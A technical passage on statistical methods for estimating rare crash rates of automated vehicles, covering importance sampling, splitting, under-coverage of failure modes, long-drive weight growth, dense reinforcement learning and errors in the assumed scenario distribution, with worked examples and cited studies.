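Suppose the tester draws 1,000 scenarios from the base distribution and keeps the 100 most dangerous. The lowest danger score among them becomes the first level. The tester then creates 1,000 new scenarios by copying those 100 and changing each copy slightly, rejecting any change that takes the score below the level. An acceptance rule based on the base distribution keeps likely scenarios more common than unlikely ones. The tester then repeats the procedure with the new scenarios. If every level keeps a tenth of the scenarios, six levels reach a probability of one in a million. No step requires a rare event, and the method uses no importance weights that could become extreme.

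In *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014), Cérou and Guyader name two practical difficulties: estimating each conditional probability efficiently and choosing the levels. The adaptive version sets the levels from the runs themselves, as in this example. Copying survivors also limits variety, because every scenario at the last level descends from a survivor of the first, and small changes seldom carry a scenario from one kind of danger to another. If a kind of failure doesn't show in the score beforehand, the scenarios that would have led to it are likely to be discarded early.

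### A narrow interval around the wrong answer

Importance sampling can miss a kind of failure in the same way. Suppose a car has two kinds of failure. Failure A, late braking in tight cut-ins, has a probability of $10^{-6}$ per scenario, and failure B, not recognising a certain trailer, has a probability of $9\times10^{-6}$, so the true total is $10^{-5}$. Time to collision shrinks steadily as scenarios approach failure A, but the car drives normally before failure B, so time to collision gives no sign of it. A search guided by time to collision therefore finds only A. The resulting proposal draws A half the time, harmless scenarios almost all the rest of the time, and B once in a billion draws.

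The tester makes 1,000 runs. About 500 of them end in failure A, each with a weight of $10^{-6}/0.5 = 2\times10^{-6}$ (taking the weights within each group as equal). The estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{500 \times 2\times10^{-6}}{1{,}000} = 10^{-6},$$

with a 95% interval of about $0.94$ to $1.06\times10^{-6}$. The interval is narrow, hundreds of failures support it, and the answer is ten times too low.

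The estimator is still unbiased, because one test in a million will contain a type B failure, with a weight of $9\times10^{-6}/10^{-9} = 9{,}000$, and produce an estimated failure "probability" of 9. The other 999,999 tests produce an estimate of $10^{-6}$, and the testers running them have no reason to doubt it.

Practitioners often check a proposal by its *effective sample size*,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

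which equals the number of runs when all weights are the same and falls towards 1 when a single weight dominates. It is a good warning against erratic weights among the scenarios drawn. Here it gives 500 for the failures alone, the highest value that 500 failures can have, and also about 500 for the whole test. Another check is that the weights of all runs should average 1, since both distributions must add up to 1. Leaving out B lowers that average by only 0.000009, far less than its random variation.

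A cleverer statistic would not help. Suppose a second car handles the trailer perfectly and otherwise behaves exactly like the first, so its true failure probability is $10^{-6}$. Tested with the same random draws, the two cars produce identical scenarios, weights and failures unless a trailer scenario comes up, which happens in one test in a million. Without a trailer scenario, any statistic computed from the runs is the same for both cars, so it can't show which one was tested.

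Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved a general version of this. Their example has one normally distributed variable, with failures in both tails and a proposal centred on one tail's failure threshold. The estimate settles at the probability of that tail alone, while the reported error looks acceptable. In a two-variable test with two separate failure regions, a cross-entropy search limited to a single normal distribution gave estimates about 50% too low, yet mostly reported a relative error under 5%. Splitting gave estimates 30–40% too low. A cross-entropy search with two normal distributions did well, but the user had to know that two were needed.

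The results of O'Kelly and colleagues may contain a milder case. For the camera-based system, importance sampling gave a lower estimate than crude Monte Carlo at all four danger thresholds, and at one of them the estimate was less than half as large (19 against 43 per 100,000). This could be chance, because the four comparisons share the same runs and the crude Monte Carlo counts are small, but under-coverage also tends to make estimates too low.

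A partial remedy is *defensive importance sampling*, which mixes some of the base distribution into the proposal. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, note that this caps the variance. If a tenth of the draws come from the base distribution, no weight can exceed 10, and an estimate of 9 becomes impossible. But only 100 of 1,000 runs would then be ordinary draws, and the chance that any of them hits failure B is about one in 1,100. The tester in the example would almost certainly still report $10^{-6}$. A million ordinary runs would probably reveal the error, by producing about ten failures instead of the predicted one. For much rarer failures, that check would take as many runs as the crude Monte Carlo test that importance sampling was supposed to replace.

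### Dominating points and a certified upper bound

To rule out under-coverage, the tester has to assume something about where failures can lie. Arief and colleagues built their method, Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation, on *dominating points*. A dominating point is the most probable failure in its part of the scenario space. For normally distributed scenarios with mean $\lambda$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the first one is the failure that minimises

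$$(x-\lambda)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\lambda),$$

the squared distance from the average scenario, measured in units of natural variation. The search then draws a plane through that point, sets aside everything beyond it, and looks for the most probable failure among those that remain. It repeats this until no failures are left. A proposal that mixes normal distributions centred on all the dominating points is provably efficient under certain conditions, while a proposal that misses even one may have the flaw just described.

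The search requires a map of the failure region, which a black box doesn't provide, so the method first learns one:

1. The tester runs some scenarios, preferably near the edge of failure, and labels each as safe or failed.
2. A neural network learns to separate the two groups.
3. The tester shifts the network's cut-off until it calls a scenario safe only if some tested scenario was at least as extreme in every variable and still turned out safe. Everything else counts as dangerous, including whatever nobody has tried.
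4. An optimisation program finds the dominating points of this enlarged danger region, and importance sampling estimates the region's probability.

The fourth step doesn't run the simulator, because it asks only whether the network calls a scenario dangerous. The result is an upper bound, with a guarantee that Arief and colleagues call a relaxed efficiency certificate:

$$\Pr\big(\hat p < (1-\varepsilon)\,p\big) \le \delta.$$

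The estimate is unlikely (probability at most $\delta$) to fall short of the true failure probability $p$ by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $p$, but it may be far too high. The number of runs needed grows only as a power of $\log(1/p)$, so failures a million times rarer don't require a million times as many runs.

The guarantee assumes *orthogonal monotonicity*, which means that if a scenario causes a failure, any scenario at least as extreme in every variable also does. This is plausible for braking, since a car that can't stop in time when the car ahead brakes hard won't stop in time when it brakes harder. It is much less plausible for perception. A camera system may miss a grey trailer under a grey sky but recognise it in both brighter and darker conditions, so a safe result in the dark doesn't rule out a failure at dusk. In the invented example, the guarantee would cover failure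 B only if B followed the same rule as A.

The certificate also requires a known base distribution with light tails. Normal and exponential distributions qualify, but the Pareto distribution that the lane-change study fitted to inverse range qualifies only if its tail is cut off. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), the fuller account of the method, leaves other distributions to future work. If the base distribution is wrong, the certificate holds for the wrong probability.

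In both papers' driving test, a lead car chose a new random acceleration every four seconds for a minute, which makes 15 variables. The car behind it followed a standard formula for human-like driving. To check monotonicity, the researchers plotted pairs of the first five variables with the rest held fixed, and the crashes lay where they would if the assumption held. This supports the assumption but does not establish it in all 15 dimensions. Crude Monte Carlo found no crashes in 10,000 runs. The new method used 42 dominating points, and Arief and colleagues said that checking whether the crash rate was below $10^{-8}$ takes about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds, against 3.7 months for crude Monte Carlo.

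An upper bound on the failure rate can show that a car meets a safety target, but it is a poor way to compare two cars because the one with the higher bound may be safer. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, therefore gave up the guaranteed bound to get an estimate closer to the true rate. Their version, Deep Importance Sampling, builds the proposal from the network's best estimate of the failure region, then runs the real system on every sampled case. They tested it on a simulated car with one car cutting in and another following close behind, and on a traffic-sign classifier given images with random noise added to each pixel.

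| Method | Driving: runs for 20% error | Driving: estimate ÷ reference | Signs: runs for 10% error | Signs: estimate ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude Monte Carlo | 431,210 | 1 | 18.2 million | 1 |
| Deep Importance Sampling | 178,832 | 1.01 | 418,983 | 1.02 |
| Upper bound | 32,044 | 5.33 | 118,370 | 14.26 |
| Upper bound, refined in rounds | 40,231 | 2.49 | 199,372 | 9.54 |

The near-perfect agreement in the second row is weaker evidence than it looks. Arief and colleagues describe the reference as a crude Monte Carlo estimate from a million runs. At the failure rates they found, a million runs would contain about 20 crashes or two misread signs, too few to confirm an estimate to within 1 or 2%. The search for dominating points in the sign test took 72 hours to find 100 and then stopped, although many more remained. According to the theory in the 2021 papers, a proposal that leaves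 out dominating points is not protected against under-coverage.

### Estimating a rate and searching for failures

*Adaptive stress testing* instead looks for the most likely failure. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, to steer the simulated surroundings towards a failure. The reward also favours likely events. Corso and colleagues describe one application in which the search controlled a pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors. They warn that such a search may find only one kind of failure.

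Finding a failure in simulation can be enough for engineers, because they can repair the defect even if the assumed base distribution is wrong. But stress testing doesn't give a failure rate, even though it takes likelihood into account, which worst-case search does not. A rate depends on the total probability of all failures, which can't be inferred from the likelihood of one scenario. The most likely crash may belong to a narrow group that hardly ever occurs, while thousands of individually less likely crashes add up to a much larger risk. A search that finds no failures doesn't give a rate either, because it didn't draw its scenarios with known probabilities, and the rule of three applies only to runs drawn from the base distribution.

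Importance sampling can partly do both jobs, finding failures and estimating how often they occur. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that their proposal still finds dangerous scenarios when the base distribution is inaccurate, and ranks them by how likely they are under that distribution. An inaccurate base distribution makes the ranking and the estimated rate unreliable, but the list of failures is still useful. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) lets an adversary alter the surroundings at every step, as stress testing does, but also records the weights needed to recover a failure rate. In a small grid world where the agent failed about once in 250 attempts, estimating the rate this way took 552 attempts on average, compared with 19,306 for crude Monte Carlo.

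Search can also find the failures that an estimate needs to cover. When scenarios are normally distributed, the most likely failure, which stress testing looks for, is the first dominating point. An estimate needs the other dominating points too, so a tester can run several searches from different starting points and build a proposal around everything they find. Corso and colleagues do something similar by training several proposals together and weighting each run against their mixture. Each new kind of failure found removes one source of under-coverage. If the system is a black box and can't be assumed to be monotonic, the estimate still covers only the kinds of failure that some search has reached.

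## Long drives in full traffic, 2021–2026

The tests described so far covered short drives with a few other vehicles. On a real commute, a car passes hundreds of others, and any of them may brake, speed up or change lanes. A tester can draw all these decisions from a proposal distribution, but each altered decision multiplies the importance weight by another factor. The product of thousands of factors usually varies too much between runs to give a usable estimate.

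### How weights grow with the number of steps

Let $s_k$ be the positions and speeds of all vehicles at step $k$, and $u_k$ what the surrounding traffic does next. The importance weight of the whole trajectory is then a product of one ratio per step:

$$w = \prod_{k=1}^{T} \frac{f(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}.$$

The car under test reacts to a given traffic state in the same way whichever distribution the traffic came from, so the probabilities of its decisions cancel out of the importance weight.

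Each ratio averages 1 under the proposal, and so does the product. The number of runs depends on the second moment, which is the average of the squared weight, and for independent steps the second moments multiply. Suppose a driver brakes with probability 50% at each step and the tester raises this to 55%. The second moment of one ratio is $0.5^2/0.55 + 0.5^2/0.45$, or about 1.01. Over many steps it becomes

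$$1.01^{50} \approx 1.6, \qquad 1.01^{1{,}000} \approx 21{,}000, \qquad 1.01^{10{,}000} \approx 1.6\times10^{43}.$$

At ten decisions a second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes and 10,000 take about 17 minutes.

If the altered decisions don't affect whether the car crashes, these numbers multiply the term $E_q[I\,w^2]$ in the sample-size formula, and so roughly multiply the number of runs needed. A test that needed 1,000 runs would need about 1,600 after 50 such alterations and about 21 million after 1,000 alterations. After 10,000 alterations, no computer could finish the test.

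The second moment exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it counts gigantic weights that are so improbable that a test almost never contains one. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, found a better measure. For a rare event, the number of runs needed is roughly

$$n \approx \exp\big(D(q^*\,\|\,q)\big),$$

where $q^*$ is the ideal proposal, which contains only failures, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same quantity that the cross-entropy method tries to minimise. With many fewer runs than this, the estimate will probably be too low. With many more, it will probably be close to the truth. The threshold is somewhat blurred, by an amount that depends on how much the logarithm of the weight varies between failures.

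For the driver who brakes 55% of the time, each irrelevant step adds 0.005 to the divergence. A thousand such steps multiply the number of runs needed by about 150 instead of 21,000, and ten thousand multiply it by about $7\times10^{21}$. The growth is slower but still exponential, so long drives need too many runs even with the better formula.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) proved an exact condition for accuracy in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. As failures become rarer, the estimate stays accurate relative to $p$ if and only if $w/(np)$ shrinks to zero for a typical real failure. One failure adds $w/n$ to the estimate, so a typical failure's contribution must become negligible compared with $p$. In crude Monte Carlo, every weight is 1, so the expected number of failures, $np$, must grow without limit.

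A tester can't easily check such a condition from the test results because, as Chatterjee and Diaconis warn, a test that misses the large weights also underestimates the variance.

### Altering one vehicle at critical moments

A step that the tester does not change has a ratio of 1 and adds nothing to the variance. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) therefore changed as few decisions as possible. They pointed out that about 91.5% of fatal injuries in American traffic in 2018 occurred in crashes involving only one or two vehicles. Even in heavy traffic, then, most of the surrounding cars are not involved in a given crash.

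The base distribution came from the Ann Arbor recordings and a second Michigan project, limited to highway driving in daylight on dry roads. Once a second, each simulated driver chose one of 33 manoeuvres: a left or right lane change, or one of 31 levels of braking and acceleration. The probability of each choice matched how often recorded drivers had made it in a similar situation.

The altered version, which the researchers call the naturalistic and adversarial driving environment, adds a calculation to each step:

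1. For every manoeuvre of every nearby vehicle, the program multiplies the manoeuvre's natural probability by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash with the car under test. The product, $V(u \mid s)$, is the manoeuvre's *criticality*.
2. It adds up the criticality of each vehicle's manoeuvres. If every total is zero, all vehicles drive naturally.
3. Otherwise it picks the vehicle with the highest total and draws that vehicle's manoeuvre from

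$$q(u \mid s) = \varepsilon\, f(u \mid s) + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{V(u \mid s)}{\sum_{u'} V(u' \mid s)}.$$

The first part of the proposal mixes in natural driving, as in defensive importance sampling. The second part chooses manoeuvres in proportion to the crash risk they carry, which approximates the ideal proposal for a single decision. All other vehicles follow the base distribution, so each critical moment contributes only one ratio to the weight.

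Step 1 requires the chance of a crash, which a tester can't calculate for a black box. Feng and colleagues used simple published models of car-following and lane-changing in place of the car under test. Criticality is therefore only an estimate, and testers still have to run the real software in the simulator to see whether the car crashes.

The researchers tested two simulated vehicles. They built the first from the same kinds of model as the stand-in and trained the second by reinforcement learning. The program altered five to seven manoeuvres per mile, about 1.6% of those made by the nearest eight cars. Each run covered 400 metres, and testing stopped when the margin of error fell to 30%.

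For the first vehicle, this took 87,400 runs instead of 43.9 million, an acceleration factor of about 500 in runs. For the second, it took 23,200 instead of 141 million, a factor of about 6,000. These factors are very rough. When the researchers repeated the experiment ten times for each of three values of $\varepsilon$, the second vehicle needed between 2,270 and 9,400 runs on average, which would put its factor between 15,000 and 62,000. The weighted rates of all five crash types agreed with crude Monte Carlo within the margin of error.

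The first vehicle is an easy case because the stand-in closely resembles it. The second is better evidence that the method tolerates some mismatch. But Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, warn that the estimate may be too low if the tested car is unsafe in situations that the stand-in handles well, which is another case of under-coverage. They address this by combining several stand-ins and adjusting the mixture as results come in.

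Feng and colleagues also analysed when sparse alteration should work. They split the variance into two parts. The first depends on how well the proposal fits the few altered variables, and no longer grows with the total number of variables. The second depends on how much the crash probability still varies with the variables the tester left unaltered. Sparse alteration therefore helps only if a few decisions determine whether the car crashes. The proof also assumes that these decisions are independent of the rest.

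### Rarity and dimensionality

The 2021 method relied on formulas that the researchers designed by hand. The natural next step was to have a neural network learn the proposal, but ordinary reinforcement learning made almost no progress because safety-critical events are so rare. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) distinguishes this problem from the "curse of dimensionality".

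The curse of dimensionality is that the number of test points needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. If covering one variable takes ten points, covering six with the same spacing takes a million. The *curse of rarity* is a separate problem, the lack of informative data. Developers may record millions of miles of driving and learn almost nothing about crashes, because nearly every mile is uneventful.

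Failures can be rare even when there are few variables, and a problem can have many variables without the useful events being rare. The worked example of a single hazard that causes a failure above 14 has only one variable, but crude Monte Carlo produces a failure only about once in 1.2 million runs. Liu and Feng put the number of states in Go at around $10^{360}$, but every game ends in a result that a program can learn from. Driving has both problems. Importance sampling is the standard method for rare events, but its weights deteriorate as variables are added. Deep learning is the standard method for handling many variables, but it gets hardly any signal when the events that matter are rare.

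Liu and Feng express the second difficulty in terms of the gradient, the average over training data that shows how to adjust a network's parameters. Suppose that only a fraction $\rho$ of the data is critical and that the rest contributes zero on average. Dropping the rest then leaves the expected gradient unchanged and removes its noise:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{all data}} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\,\sigma^2_{\text{critical data}}.$$

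If one data point in a million is critical, training on everything has at least a million times the variance of training on the critical data alone. The result assumes that the size of a data point's contribution doesn't depend on whether it is critical. Liu and Feng think this is reasonable early in training, when the network's parameters are still random. They add that the critical data must include near misses as well as crashes, because the network needs examples of cars escaping danger.

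### Training only on critical moments

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) developed this idea into *dense reinforcement learning*. The program deletes every moment when no nearby vehicle poses a threat and joins the remaining moments, so that a crash at the end of a run trains the program on the few decisions that led to it.

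In a first trial, a network controlled the eight cars nearest to the car under test and was rewarded for causing a crash. The program discarded 80.5% of the runs entirely and 99.3% of all time steps from the training data. The network learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical network trained on all the data did not.

Causing crashes isn't enough to estimate a rate, for which the weights must also stay under control. In the main experiments, the network therefore set only one number at each critical moment, the probability that the most critical vehicle makes its dangerous manoeuvre. The reward for a run $x$ was

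$$r(x) = -\,I(x)\,w_q(x)\,w_b(x),$$

where $w_q$ is the run's weight under the proposal being learned and $w_b$ its weight under a second distribution, $b$, which generates the training runs. Averaged over runs from $b$, the reward equals $-E_q[I\,w_q^2]$. This is the term that determines the sample size, so maximising the reward minimises the number of runs needed.

The distribution $b$ stayed fixed throughout training. When the researchers instead generated training runs from the proposal, the crash rate in training rose and the network seemed to be improving, but the resulting test underestimated the true crash rate.

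To see whether the method would survive longer drives, Feng and colleagues varied the length of a run. On a simulated three-lane highway the results were:

| Length of each run | Crude Monte Carlo runs (calculated) | Accelerated runs | Ratio of runs | Total accelerated distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 | 18,000 km |
| 2 km | 25 million | 17,000 | 1,500 | 34,000 km |
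| 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 | 18,000 km |
| 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 | 45,000 km |

The last column, which multiplies the number of runs by their length, is the most informative. The 25 km drives needed two and a half times as much total distance as the 400 m ones, far less than they would have needed if the weights had exploded. At every length the program classed more than 99.7% of the steps as uncritical. The share of critical steps was 0.24% for the 25 km drives, which would leave only 24 ratios to multiply on a drive of 10,000 steps. These ratios vary much more than the 1.01 of the braking example, but there are few enough of them for the product to remain usable.

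Most 400 m runs contained no critical moment, but about 91% of the 25 km runs contained at least one. When a crash occurs near the end of a long drive, its weight includes the likelihood ratios from every earlier alteration, even those that had no bearing on the crash. This may be why the acceleration factor fell to 940 on the longer drives.

The method also worked on a simulation of a real roundabout in Germany, where it needed 3,760 runs instead of 8.91 million. In the highway tests, it sped up testing of a second simulated vehicle by a factor of about 1,000 without retraining.

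The researchers then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running the open-source driving system Autoware, on a 4 km highway track at the American Center for Mobility and on Mcity's urban track. The surrounding traffic existed only in a simulator synchronized with the car's movements, so collisions with it caused no damage. The estimate reached a 30% margin of error after about 156 runs on the highway track and 117 on the urban track. Crude Monte Carlo would have needed 25 million and 21 million runs, so the acceleration factors, measured in runs, were about 160,000 and 180,000.

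These figures are the most impressive in the field and the hardest to check. In simulation, the researchers could compare the estimate with 234 million ordinary runs, but nobody can drive a real car round a track 25 million times. The sample-size formula also implies that at least one in six of the 156 highway runs ended in a crash, compared with about one in 300 in the simulated highway test, so the Autoware car evidently crashed often in challenging traffic. A few dozen crashes are enough for the estimate to settle, but not to rule out under-coverage.

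### The 2026 behavioural safety assessment

By October 2026 the method had become half of a proposed safety assessment that an independent organisation could run before a vehicle is deployed. Liu and colleagues call this half the Driving Intelligence Test, and it still estimates a crash rate by importance sampling. The other half, the Behavioral Competency Test, is like a driving exam that checks 14 skills, such as reacting to a cut-in or merging into a roundabout. It deliberately does not estimate a crash rate. The examiners choose cases to cover each skill at several levels of risk, and a vehicle fails a skill if it has one collision.

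The confidence level stated when a car passes a skill depends on the assumption that a car that passes one case is likely to pass similar ones. In their worked example, Liu and colleagues set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero.

Liu and colleagues applied both halves to Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, in a simulation of Mcity. It passed 6 of the 14 skills. It handled cut-ins, traffic lights and pedestrians at crosswalks without a collision, but hit pedestrians who crossed elsewhere in 79% of cases. The 79% figure is not an estimate of how often it would hit such pedestrians on real roads, because the examiners chose mostly hard cases.

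In the Driving Intelligence Test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps and crashed an estimated 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate in Michigan. The test also exposed specific faults. For example, Autoware stopped and stayed stuck in a small roundabout when another car cut in at a particular angle, and its developers fixed this after receiving the report.

The rate of 3.01 per 1,000 miles applies to real roads only if the simulated traffic is realistic. Recordings of ordinary driving contain too few crashes to show how often human drivers cause them, so Liu and colleagues gave each simulated driver a small probability of overlooking a nearby vehicle. They then adjusted these probabilities until the mix of crash types resembled that in police records. With human drivers only, the simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's statistics.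 This match is reassuring, but it is partly a result of the tuning, and it does not show that the simulated drivers would react realistically to an automated car.

The simulator told Autoware exactly where every other road user was, so the test could not detect perception errors. The laps also followed one route through a small test town with three roundabouts, while the human rate comes from ordinary roads. The result is therefore best read as a crash rate for Autoware's decision-making on the Mcity route.

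The assessment demonstrates the full procedure, but on software so unsafe that the test needed little acceleration. At three crashes per 1,000 miles, ordinary simulation (crude Monte Carlo) would reach a 30% margin of error, at 90% confidence, after about 10,000 miles. For a car as safe as a human driver, it would take about 10 million miles.

The track tests were even smaller. A Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software passed all ten of its test cases, which covered two skills and used a robotic dummy car and a dummy child. A Lincoln MKZ running Autoware drove several laps among virtual cars and crashed repeatedly. Liu and colleagues present both as demonstrations that the tests work on real vehicles, and give no crash rate for the Tesla. They had released an earlier version of the work in May 2025, before publication.

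### Why so few alterations are enough

An encounter in traffic lasts only seconds. Two cars come close, one brakes or swerves, and they either collide or separate. A crash in the twentieth kilometre of a drive rarely depends on what another driver did in the second kilometre. A long drive is therefore close to a series of short, unrelated tests, and the tester can leave the driving between encounters unchanged.

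Danger is also easy to calculate in advance. The positions and speeds of two cars are a good guide to whether they could collide in the next few seconds, even without any knowledge of the software in either. In the 2021 study, learning the crash risk of every manoeuvre in car-following took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. Without such a measure, a program could not identify the 0.3% of steps to alter, and altering every step would make the weights explode again.

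The tester also knows both probabilities in each ratio. A simulated driver has only 33 options, recordings show how often real drivers choose each one, and the tester sets the altered probabilities. If the surrounding drivers could do thousands of things, most of them never recorded, the tester would have no reliable value for the numerator, which is the probability that a real driver makes a given choice.

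A criticality score based on other drivers' manoeuvres does not predict failures that those drivers don't provoke, such as the unrecognised trailer in the earlier example, so these failures occur no more often in the test than on the road. Feng and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that their environment did not test perception, for example in bad weather. They thought it could if researchers found a way to measure how hard a scene is to perceive and identified the few variables that make it hard.

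## What happens when the assumed scenario distribution is wrong

The tester chose the proposal distribution, so the denominator of each importance weight is exact, but the numerator usually comes from a curve fitted to recorded driving. If $\hat f$ is the fitted distribution and $f$ the true one, the average of the weighted failures settles at

$$E_q\left[I(x)\,\frac{\hat f(x)}{q(x)}\right] = \int I(x)\,\hat f(x)\,dx.$$

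This is what the failure probability would be if scenarios followed $\hat f$. The weights correct for the tester's skewed sampling but not for any error in $\hat f$.

In the earlier one-variable example, the hazard had a mean of 1 and the car failed above 14, with probability $e^{-14}$, or $8.3\times10^{-7}$. If the true mean is 1.2, the failure probability is $e^{-14/1.2}$, or $8.6\times10^{-6}$, about ten times higher. A tester who still assumes a mean of 1 draws the same 770 hazards from the same proposal, sees the same failures and gives them the same weights, so the estimate is still $8.3\times10^{-7}$, give or take 20%. That margin doesn't reflect the error in the assumed mean, because the calculation never uses the true mean. A hundred times as many runs would shrink the margin to 2%, but the estimate would still be about a tenth of the true probability.

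Such errors have a larger effect when the failure is rarer. With threshold $t$ and mean $m$, the failure probability is $p = e^{-t/m}$, so a small percentage error in $m$ produces a percentage error in $p$ $t/m = \ln(1/p)$ times as large. The multiplier is 14 here and 18 for a failure with probability one in 100 million.

Crude Monte Carlo in a simulator has the same weakness if it draws from $\hat f$. Only driving on real roads avoids it, because there the scenarios come from $f$ itself.

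An error in the mean is easy to catch. The average of $n$ recorded hazards has a relative standard error of $1/\sqrt n$, so about 8,000 recordings would be enough to estimate $p$ to within 20% at the tester's 80% confidence, and the lane-change study had 174,000. Errors that even a large set of recordings doesn't reveal are more dangerous.

### Failure probability per scenario

Xingyu Zhao and colleagues call $p$ the *probability of failure per scenario* when it covers the operational profile of the whole design domain. Published scenario-based estimates usually cover only one type of scenario, such as a cut-in. Most statistical work on whole vehicles counts miles instead of scenarios.

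Testers using scenario-based testing can't yet determine when to stop, how much risk remains, whether the method always improves a car more than random driving does, or how simulator errors affect the result. The decision to stop depends on the remaining risk, which they can't calculate without the scenario distribution.

On improving the car, their simplest model has a single fault, which a random scenario triggers with probability $r$. After $t$ random scenarios the fault is still undetected with probability $(1-r)^t$, so the expected failure probability after testing and repair is

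$$r\,(1-r)^t.$$

If each directed test has a probability $d$ of triggering the fault, the expected risk remaining after $t$ tests becomes $r(1-d)^t$. Directed testing is better exactly when $d$ exceeds $r$, the probability that a random test triggers the fault. For a fault that appears once in 100,000 random scenarios, 10,000 random tests leave about 90% of the risk. The same number of directed tests removes nearly all of it if they trigger the fault once in 1,000 attempts, but leaves 99% if they target the wrong situations and $d$ is one in a million.

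### A misfitted tail

Suppose that 999 scenarios in 1,000 follow the exponential distribution with mean 1, and the remaining one, perhaps involving a drunk driver, follows one with mean 3. The overall mean rises only to 1.002, but the failure probability rises to $1.0\times10^{-5}$, about 12 times the original. Among 174,000 recordings, about 14 would exceed a hazard of 10, compared with the eight expected if every scenario followed the original distribution. An excess that large would occur by chance in about one dataset in 30, so a careful analyst could easily dismiss it.

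The lane-change study modeled inverse time to collision with an exponential curve, although a Pareto curve fitted almost equally well. Two curves that closely match over the recorded range can differ enormously beyond it, where the crashes occur.

The effect of a missing tail depends on how failures arise. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (Huang, Lam and Liu, 2024) examines how cutting off the tester's distribution at some maximum value affects the estimated probability that the sum of many independent inputs exceeds a high level. When the inputs have light tails, as in normal and exponential distributions, an extreme sum usually comes from many slightly high inputs. Recordings cover such values well, so the cut-off does little harm. With heavy tails, as in the Pareto distribution, an extreme sum usually comes from one enormous input, and a cut-off that excludes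 it removes almost all of the failure probability from the estimate.

The *bootstrap*, a standard way to measure this kind of uncertainty, repeats the estimate on random resamples of the recordings and measures how much the results vary. For heavy-tailed inputs, Huang and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were far too narrow, even when the number of recordings approached $1/p$. Resampling can't produce a value more extreme than any in the data. Fitting a separate curve to the largest observations helped somewhat but introduced its own bias. Their estimate of how heavy the tail is did identify the risky cases, so testers can at least use it to decide when to collect more data.

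Learned models of human drivers have a similar limit. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) argue in *Limits of probabilistic safety guarantees when considering human uncertainty* that current learning methods are ill-equipped for the tiny probabilities that safety-critical driving requires.

### Surprises missing from the recordings

A fitted distribution can also leave out whole types of scenario. The lane-change model had variables for speed, range and time to collision, but none for a worker holding a stop sign. No choice of proposal distribution can correct this, because the simulator can't draw a scenario it can't represent.

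Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that such omissions may account for most of the remaining danger. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk to a NASA workshop, imagined a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and compared two explanations for that rate. The rows on repeated kinds and total failures follow from his numbers:

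| After a billion test miles | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average miles between meetings with one particular kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Failures during the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds met at least once | 100 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds met more than once | 100 | about 5 |
| Miles between failures after developers fix every kind they met | no failures left | 1.01 million |

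In both cases the test measures the initial failure rate correctly, but the cases differ once developers try to improve the car. If there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, driving a billion miles and making about 1,000 successful repairs improves the car by 1%.

The same case shows how a simulation can underestimate the failure rate. Suppose the developers build a simulator from everything recorded during the billion miles and run the repaired car through it. The car handles every recorded surprise, so the estimated failure rate is zero, but on the road the car still fails once every 1.01 million miles. To estimate the rate accurately, the developers need new recordings made after the repairs.

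Testers can count how often each kind of surprise recurs. If nearly every surprise is new, most of the risk probably lies in situations that nobody has recorded yet. The count depends on deciding when two surprises are of the same kind, which is partly a matter of judgement.

Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" in his 2018 slides, but in his later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he says he expects the real world to have one. He adds that many surprises are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign may be a pedestrian resting or a construction worker about to turn the sign round, and the car should behave differently for each. He also warns that retraining on a known surprise may not fix it. His 2018 calculation assumes that every repair works, so it looks optimistic.

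### Drivers who react to the automated car

An automated car may change the behaviour of the drivers around it. If it leaves long gaps, for example, more drivers will cut in. Suppose they do so every 4 miles instead of every 7.64. The crash rate per mile then nearly doubles, although the car handles each cut-in exactly as before. (The 4 miles are invented.)

The base distribution therefore depends on the car under test. A traffic model that is accurate for one car could be wrong for another, and a software update that makes a car more cautious could make last year's traffic model out of date.

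As an automated car's own mistakes become rarer, its crash rate depends more on what other drivers do. Waymo reports that its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had over the same distance, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes (88, where the human rate predicts 169). Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth in the human benchmark. Drivers behind a Waymo may misjudge when it will brake, or they may behave normally and the car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. The crash totals can't distinguish between these explanations.

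### Errors in the simulator

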